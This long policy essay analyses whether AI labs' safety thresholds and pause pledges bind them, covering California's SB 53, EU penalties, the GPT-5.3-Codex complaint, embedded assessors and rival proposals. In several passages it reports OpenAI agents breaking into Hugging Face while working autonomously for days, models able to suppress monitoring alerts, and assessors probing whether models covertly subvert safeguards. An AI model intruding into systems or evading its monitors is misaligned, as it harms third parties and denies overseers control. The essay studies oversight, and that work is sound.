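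Incidents were the most reliable cause of a halt, probably because they left nothing to dispute. Nobody at OpenAI could claim in September that its network restrictions worked, whereas a test score near a threshold leaves much more to interpret. But thresholds are supposed to make a company act before harm occurs, and a company that stops only after an incident has already let it happen. These incidents did limited damage, but the first one involving a biological weapon might do much more.

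The effect of outside pressure is the hardest to measure, because the pressure was present all autumn and no company said it had acted because of it. The Critical threshold at least let outsiders criticise OpenAI by comparing the halt it had promised with what it did. They can't do this with Anthropic's delay, which was voluntary. Anthropic sets the standard, decides in January whether it has met it, and can start the run without breaking any promise. The delay would be a more informative test if Anthropic's security were still not good enough in January and a rival had just launched a better model.

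## Can law, outside assessors or agreement among rivals make a threshold bind?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how long their 2026 delays would last, and nobody outside either company could extend them. A self-interested lab waits only if it loses no more by waiting than s + pL, where s is what the lab gains from its own safety, p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and L is what the lab would then lose. Law can raise L, assessors with access to the company can raise p, and an agreement among rivals can reduce what a lab loses by waiting.

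### What the laws require of a framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). They may leave out trade secrets and security details, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who report certain violations (CalMatters bill digest), which makes outsiders slightly more likely to hear of a breach.

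The company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons, so the public may learn of a weaker threshold only after it has taken effect. Anthropic goes further than the law requires by promising in its policy to publish amendments no later than the day they take effect.

An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. Acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so California lets companies design their own precautions while it collects evidence for later laws. On this view, SB 53 serves its purpose even when a company publicly weakens a threshold, because lawmakers learn from the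 change. This is a fair account of the law's purpose, but it also means that SB 53 was never likely to hold a company to a threshold it wanted to abandon.

Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 because Governor Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Illinois later took a similar approach in SB 315.

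The European Union's AI Act goes further and obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Its code of practice is one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and must send the EU's AI Office any update to its framework within five business days. The company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk, but the regulator sees the framework's full text.

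### How large are the penalties?

Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, a lab with s of $50 million, p of 0.8 and L of $200 million would accept a delay that cost up to $210 million. Adding $1 million to L raises that ceiling by only $0.8 million. California's total would be higher if a court counted many violations, but the difference would matter little to a lab that stood to lose $1 billion by waiting.

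The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If the Commission imposed the full fine every time outsiders noticed a breach, the ceiling would rise from $210 million to $690 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. But a company that departs from its framework does not automatically break the AI Act, because it can try to show that it dealt with the risk another way.

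A lawsuit may also cost a company far more than a fine, through legal fees, management time and lost customers, and a court can order the company to change what it does. How much SB 53 adds to L therefore depends on whether California enforces it. Within weeks, a watchdog group gave the state an opportunity to do so.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not rule out High cyber ability, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on tests involving hacking competitions, flaws in web applications, and long attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI treated the model as High and added safeguards against misuse by customers.

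OpenAI's framework also required protection against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have this protection and had therefore violated SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the protection only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

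OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to carry out complicated sabotage. But OpenAI admitted that the text could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the protection. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI therefore went ahead despite doubt about autonomy, although it had treated doubt about cyber ability as a reason for safeguards.

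OpenAI also admits in the system card that it monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. The dispute therefore depended almost entirely on whether the requirement applied. The Midas Project had the stronger case on the published wording.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it when necessary, and don't break it or lie about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the complaint by amending one sentence before the launch.

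The same problem returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics who thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. Johnston agreed with the critics on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. He also asked where the safeguards from the February dispute were, now that a model had worked independently for days.

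### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These claims rest on general laws that long predate AI frameworks. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

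The suit could have much more serious consequences than SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could face a large penalty for breaking its safety promises, even if no AI law required it to make them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it has responded openly with detailed reports and stronger safeguards.

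The suit could also discourage openness. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing such findings helps other labs and the public, but it also gives prosecutors evidence. Courts and lawmakers could reduce this problem by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

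### Would companies promise less?

If a law lets companies write their own frameworks and punishes departures from them, companies have a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises to stop training if a model scores above 80 on a named test, and another promises to stop if its leaders judge the risk unacceptable. If each broke its promise, an attorney general might have a 90 percent chance of proving it against the first lab and a 10 percent chance against the second. If losing the case cost either lab $100 million, the first would expect to lose $90 million and the second $10 million. A lab that is unsure whether it will keep its promise can therefore reduce its expected loss from breaking it by $80 million if it makes the vaguer promise.

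A lab that is sure it will keep its promise loses little by making it precise. Precise promises could therefore become rarer but more informative, because a lab that made one would be taking a risk that its rivals had avoided.

A company can avoid a threshold even more easily by amending it. Breaking a threshold may bring a lawsuit, but weakening it first requires only a published explanation. SB 53 is therefore more likely to penalize a company that breaks its threshold through carelessness or haste than one that foresees the conflict and amends the threshold in time.

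Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a lab will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". The separation may have innocent causes, such as the law covering different risks, but it can also keep a company's more ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce. But the fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noted suggest that the laws encourage companies with thin frameworks to write more, even if they give companies with ambitious ones a reason to be careful about what they promise.

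Lawmakers could correct much of this by imposing a notice period that a company could not remove, and by applying the old threshold to any model already in training. They could also set a minimum standard, so that a company could not escape its duties by promising almost nothing.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Better enforcement does little if outsiders cannot see what happens inside a lab. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and in September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations.

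| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
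| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | "Deep access", which the company has not defined |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* is the main source for the areas of work, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is the source for most of the terms. Assessors may get substantial access, including to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are useful for an outsider to check because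 a model that subverted its safeguards could make every other precaution unreliable.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has too much control over outside assessments. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

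Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks people should welcome the agreements but recognise that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems right that they fall short, because an employee does not normally need the company's permission for each colleague they speak to. Some limits are reasonable, since a lab has to guard its methods from rivals and its weights from thieves, but OpenAI should have mentioned them when it made the pledge. Mowshowitz also writes that labs in general have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

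The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

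Assessors who get access may also still not understand what they find. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four months is much better than six days, but the amount of material will grow too.

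The reported terms don't give assessors the power to stop a training run or a release. The assessors' main tasks also don't include checking whether OpenAI has kept the promises in its Preparedness Framework, though their findings could be relevant to that question. The nuclear industry's inspectors could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant. If METR found that OpenAI's monitoring did not work, it could tell the public, but OpenAI would decide what to do.

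Inspection and penalties therefore make each other more effective. If s is 50, p is 0.4 and L is 50, in millions of dollars for s and L, a lab will accept a cost of up to 70. Raising p to 0.8 lifts this to 90, and raising L to 200 instead lifts it to 130. Doing both lifts it to 210, a gain of 140, compared with 80 for the two separate gains added together. California took a step toward combining inspection and penalties in September, when Newsom signed two laws that outline a system of independent auditing for AI.

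### If everyone had to wait

Even strong penalties may not make a lab keep its promise if waiting means losing the market. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $1 billion, including $850 million in business lost to rivals. If its rivals waited too, the delay would cost $150 million. The lab in the earlier example, which would accept a cost of up to $210 million, would then keep its promise without stronger penalties. But if some rivals stayed outside the agreement and took half of that business, the delay would cost $575 million, and the lab would break its promise.

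An agreement therefore has to include the companies that matter, and each must be able to tell whether the others are complying. Competition law may also discourage rivals from jointly limiting what they develop, which is one reason to involve a government.

Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

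The accord can give outsiders better information, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its assessors. But as reported, it does not set a level of ability at which all six companies would stop. A signatory that paused would still have to expect the others to carry on, so the accord does little to make a threshold easier to honour.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of capability thresholds, and that a lab pass each one only after showing it has sufficient safeguards. They also want limits on how far AI can exceed human ability, and these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Their proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

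OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the fragments that actually came next. If it assigned 1/2 and 1/8 to two correct fragments, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if each fragment had been one of four equally likely options.

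This measure has advantages over words such as "meaningful" and "significant". It is a number, it takes little computation, and two labs could use it to compare their models without revealing how they built them. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive, and calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

But perplexity measures danger only indirectly. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network, because of later training or the tools they can use. The score also depends on the text the labs choose for the test and on how each model divides it into fragments. Training a model on the test text would give it a misleadingly good score, and a lab that wanted to stay below a threshold might look for ways to get a bad one. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations,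 which would help, but those evaluations would bring back some of the disputes that a single number avoids.

For the first threshold, a lab would have to show that people could still monitor what its models do. This is a sensible starting point because a lab that cannot tell what its model is doing will also struggle to show that its other safeguards work.

OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that it also has not named an inspector or any consequence for breaking the rules. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said that "the details will matter a lot" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, and that every leading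 lab should be willing to commit to the same. Without a test for when control is at risk, a lab could make that commitment and never have to change what it does.

### Amodei's waiting period

The same day, Amodei published a different plan, an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, and let evaluators work inside the company. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

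The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set a company back about 45 days, a large sacrifice if it acted alone. If the law imposed the same wait on every American lab, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

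A waiting period is also easier to enforce than a capability threshold. An inspector would mainly need to know when a company finished training a model and when it began using it for research, though the law would have to define which models it covers and when training ends. But the period would expire whether or not anyone had shown that the model was safe. The wait gives people time to find a problem, and the rest of Amodei's plan would have to give them the power to act on it.

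| | White House accord | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would do | Accept internal controls and outside auditors | Show sufficient safeguards at each shared threshold | Meet legal safety thresholds and wait before using new models for AI research |
| Number | No capability limit reported | A measure, but no limit | 60 to 90 days for the wait |
| Enforcer | None with legal power | Not specified | The government, which could block unsafe models |

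Amodei's plan is more specific about enforcement but is still an outline, and much would depend on who wrote the tests. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports, but doubts that anyone could specify a report's contents well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. Labs already test their models, and he sees no guarantee that auditing would have "any teeth". His objection applies less to the waiting period, which does not rely on a report.

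Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China, such as limiting chip exports. If he is wrong about the lead, an American law would reduce the disadvantage of waiting by less than he expects.

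He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law. This would preserve lawsuits such as California's and give companies a reason to guard against dangers they know about but the rules do not cover.

### Who could order a pause?

The assessors cannot order a lab to stop, but a federal bill would let the government do so. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that disobeyed, and it would license independent organisations to assess the labs. A licensed assessor's findings could then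 lead to an order to stop, not just to bad publicity.

The word "imminent" would limit this power. Capability thresholds are meant to give early warning, so a model could cross one long before anyone could show that a catastrophe was imminent, and the company would have strong reason to dispute the evidence. The secretary might therefore be able to respond to an emergency but not to enforce a threshold when a model crosses it.

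A federal law could also remove existing protections. In June, the same two representatives published a draft that would have suspended for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). If Congress passed such a provision with weak federal rules, companies might face less pressure than they do now. Amodei argues that federal law should set a minimum and that states should generally be free to go further.

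Parekh noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the prospects for regulation. But Trump dismissed the labs' calls for restraint in September, and a bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to become law. For now, no American agency has clear power to stop a lab from training a model merely because the model has crossed a threshold.

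## How can an outsider judge whether a lab's commitment is credible?

Customers, job applicants, investors and lawmakers have to decide for themselves how much to rely on a lab's promises until the law can enforce thresholds. The seven questions below apply to one promise at a time, because the same safety framework may contain a firm promise about biological weapons and an empty one about automated research.

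| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the trigger? | It is a public event or a result that others can check | It is the company's private judgement |
| Is the required action specific? | A named step, with a minimum length or standard | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Who decides, and what do they stand to gain? | Someone who loses nothing from a delay | Executives with a product to launch |
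| What would keeping the promise cost at today's revenue and pace? | No more than the company has already given up for safety | Far more than it has ever given up |
| What does breaking or amending it cost, and how much notice must the company give? | An outside penalty, and months of notice | Some criticism, and a new document the same day |
| Has the lab kept a promise that was expensive at the time? | Yes, and outsiders can estimate the cost | No expensive promise has fallen due |
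| Can staff or assessors report a breach? | Yes, without the company's permission | Only through the company |

Several of these questions resemble a standard account of accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the scholar Mark Bovens's idea that others must be able to observe what an organisation does, require it to justify itself before a competent body, and have that body impose consequences. The paper rates American regulation of medical devices as strong on this measure, partly because the regulator can withdraw a product from sale. This account leaves out how strongly a lab will be tempted to break its commitment, which the questions about cost address.

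### Asking the questions

A trigger based on a published number can still be hard to check. For example, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity scores depend on its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs and do not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A product release is a better trigger because people who disagree about other things can agree on whether it has happened.

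An outsider can test whether a promise requires a specific action by trying to describe conduct that would break it. This is easy for a promise not to release a model for 30 days, but almost impossible for a promise to take appropriate measures, since the company can call whatever it did appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of twelve companies, found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development.

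A company's governance can look independent and still leave insiders in control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. But the founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus. OpenAI wrote in November only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear which decisions the group must see.

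The cost of honouring a promise can rise even when the promise stays the same. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. If a pause stopped that growth for one quarter, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales, compared with roughly $500 million for the same pause in an average quarter of 2025. This estimate is crude. It may be too high because some growth would continue without new models, or too low because some customers who left during a pause would never come back.

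Long contracts make a pause even more expensive. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of the deals. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if it stopped training models. In 2023, Anthropic promised to ensure that it could survive a pause of several months. It probably could, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but its executives might still choose not to pause.

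An outsider can better judge the consequences of a false or broken statement by looking at where the company made it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter that is very critical of Anthropic, points out that the company disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The disclosure makes the delay easier to believe but does not oblige Anthropic to delay again. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

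Outsiders should also distinguish sacrifices a lab makes to keep a promise from those that no promise required. Anthropic's four-month delay of its Mythos models was the second kind. Its refusal to drop its limits on military use is better evidence that it keeps promises, but not that it would keep one that slowed its research.

Whether a breach is reported depends on what people inside the company may publish, as well as what they may see. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. California law gives some protection to employees who report certain violations, but it may not cover those who report a breach of a voluntary promise made only in an essay by the chief executive.

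One bad answer can cancel several good ones, so the answers should not be averaged into a score. Perfect monitoring achieves nothing if a breach has no consequences for the company, and a company that can rewrite a promise at short notice may escape it no matter how precise the trigger is.

### What the published gradings measure

The December 2025 assessment grades the safety frameworks themselves. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria that they drew from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the passages and reasoning behind every score. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

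The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The large gap in governance is encouraging in one respect, because most of what one company lacks is already written down at another. Companies can appoint an independent risk officer or involve internal auditors without any new science. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, so an outsider will often struggle to tell when a company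 should stop.

The Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index covers nine companies in its Summer 2026 edition, using public data and information from the companies. It grades them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these scores are not certifications of how safely any particular model performs in use.

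An overall grade can hide whether a company has kept the commitment an outsider is relying on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These four companies still took the top four places. Good research or openness about risks can raise a company's grade, perhaps rightly, but neither helps someone who was relying on the company to pause. Rankings also change quickly. Meta has risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

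### Why a good document is weak evidence of conduct

The December 2025 assessment lists among its limitations that companies may not do what their documents describe, and that it measured whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. For example, Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but less than three months later the company withdrew the framework's central promise to pause.

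An ambitious document is also easier for some companies to publish than for others. A developer whose best model is years behind the leaders can promise to halt at a dangerous level of ability because it does not expect to get there soon. A leading lab that makes the same promise may have to keep it soon. If its lawyers therefore insist on more cautious wording, its document will look worse even if it spends far more on safety. Anthropic came first in the scores, so this effect does not appear decisive, but it makes comparisons between leading labs and smaller companies unreliable.

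Precise wording in a safety commitment allows outsiders to recognise a breach, as The Midas Project did when it compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's published requirements. It is therefore a reason to expect that someone will notice if a lab breaks its commitment, but only a weak reason to expect that the lab will keep it.

### Three promises side by side

The table applies the questions to Anthropic's pause pledge as it stood in 2025, OpenAI's requirements for models at the Critical level, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research.

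| Question | Anthropic's pause pledge (2025) | OpenAI's Critical requirements | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger? | No. Anthropic judged whether a model might have crossed a threshold | Partly. OpenAI announced Astra's rating but made the judgement itself | No. Outsiders do not see when training ends |
| Specific action? | Fairly, for ASL-3. Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards | A halt, but OpenAI specifies what ends it | Yes, though Anthropic decides what counts as safety research |
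| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice and oversight by a board committee | Anthropic |
| Cost today? | Possibly billions of dollars a quarter | Modest for a short, partial halt, but very high for a long one | Probably a few days of research for each model |
| Cost of breaking or amending it? | Criticism and lost trust, with no minimum notice | A small fine for a breach and possible lawsuits, with no advance notice required by California | Criticism, with no known notice period |
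| Expensive promise kept? | No. Anthropic withdrew it before it required a pause | Partly, in August and September 2026 | Too new to judge |
| Can others report a breach? | Anthropic had no embedded evaluators yet | Assessors arrived in November, but checking this promise is not among their main tasks | Evaluators could check it, but nobody has said that they will |

Anthropic's pledge was credible at ASL-3, where the company had prepared the safeguards and could afford them. It was not credible at higher levels, because Anthropic could amend it without notice, had not finished the safeguards it would have to wait for, and had already added an exception in case rivals were careless. An outsider could have learned all of this in 2025 by reading the policy, but not by reading summaries of it. The policy let Anthropic use interim measures before stopping training, so it was looser than the pledge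 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* later described, a simple trigger that would have stopped training unless Anthropic was certain that AI would be safe. This verdict is easier to reach now that the outcome is known, so the pledge's fate is only modest evidence that the questions help outsiders judge credibility.

Outsiders know what the pledge required and when Anthropic withdrew it, but they have only the company's word that no model had yet reached a level that would have forced a pause. If internal test results showed that a model had reached that level, Anthropic would have broken the pledge, not just withdrawn it. Budgets or schedules from 2025 showing that Anthropic slowed a project because of the pledge would make the pledge look more credible, since they would show that it restrained the company while it was in force.

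OpenAI's promise at the Critical level is credible as a promise to add safeguards, but much less so as a promise to stop. Outsiders can see that OpenAI announced the rating, restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions and released the model 27 days after its first warning. They have only OpenAI's account of which parts of the model's development it delayed, for how long, and whether the protections were good enough. A record of which work stopped and which continued in August, checked by one of OpenAI's new assessors, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Holding back a second Critical model for months while a rival sold something similar would be stronger evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop.

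The 14-day wait has the clearest terms of the three, and Anthropic will probably keep it for now because it slows research only a little. Tech Trenches reports that METR estimated progress inside Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with about 80 percent of the speed-up coming from the company's own use of AI. If the old speed was 1 and the new speed is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the difference, and researchers without any AI would work at 1.2. Over 14 days they would lose 5.6 days of progress. The wait withholds only the newest model, so the loss should be smaller than this unless that model helps more than all the earlier ones together. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so losing all AI help would set research back by about 3 to 7 days.

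Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for almost everything else about the wait, including the day training ends, which models count and which research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has committed to logging which work used the new model or to publishing the log, and quotes Amodei's own warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Exempting safety research is sensible, but some of that research, such as finding out why a model fails at long tasks, could make the model more capable as well as safer.

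Anthropic could give outsiders a better basis for judging its commitment, without giving up much, by letting an evaluator publish two dates for each frontier model: the day training ended and the day capability research with it began. Amodei has said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and in his essay he hoped to "formalize" the company's voluntary steps over time. An early opportunity may be the policy framework on the pace of AI development that Anthropic plans to produce by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the company keeps a longer wait when a new model would greatly speed up its research and a rival has just overtaken it, outsiders will learn much more than they can from a 14-day wait that requires little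 sacrifice.

### Two errors in keeping score

An outsider should not count untested promises as kept. Suppose a lab has made ten promises. It has kept two, withdrawn one just before it became hard to keep, and not yet had to act on the other seven. The lab can truthfully say that it has never broken a promise, and an outsider who counts the untested ones as kept will give it nine out of ten. But only three promises have been tested, and the lab kept two of them. The outsider should list the other seven separately and estimate what the lab would give up if it had to keep each one now.

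Labs sometimes remove a commitment because they have met it, so a revision isn't necessarily a betrayal. In October, Anthropic removed a goal from its safety roadmap to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Someone who compared only the two versions of the roadmap would see a safety goal disappear, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months before its target date. The page preserves the original wording and describes the comparison with the bug bounties, so outsiders can ask sensible questions about the result even though Anthropic judged its own success.

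Companies do not always leave such a record. The December 2025 assessment found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell reasonable adaptation from retreat if a company publishes no log of changes. Outsiders can still ask whether a revision loosens the promise, whether a model was close to the threshold, and what evidence the company gave. An open retreat can deserve both credit and criticism. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its old commitments, but still thought it should face consequences for abandoning them.

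OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework needs the same careful reading. The promise will be firmer than before if the new version requires an outside assessor's approval before training continues, even if it drops the word "halt". A version that keeps the word will be weaker than it looks if OpenAI's leaders can end a halt on the day it begins.
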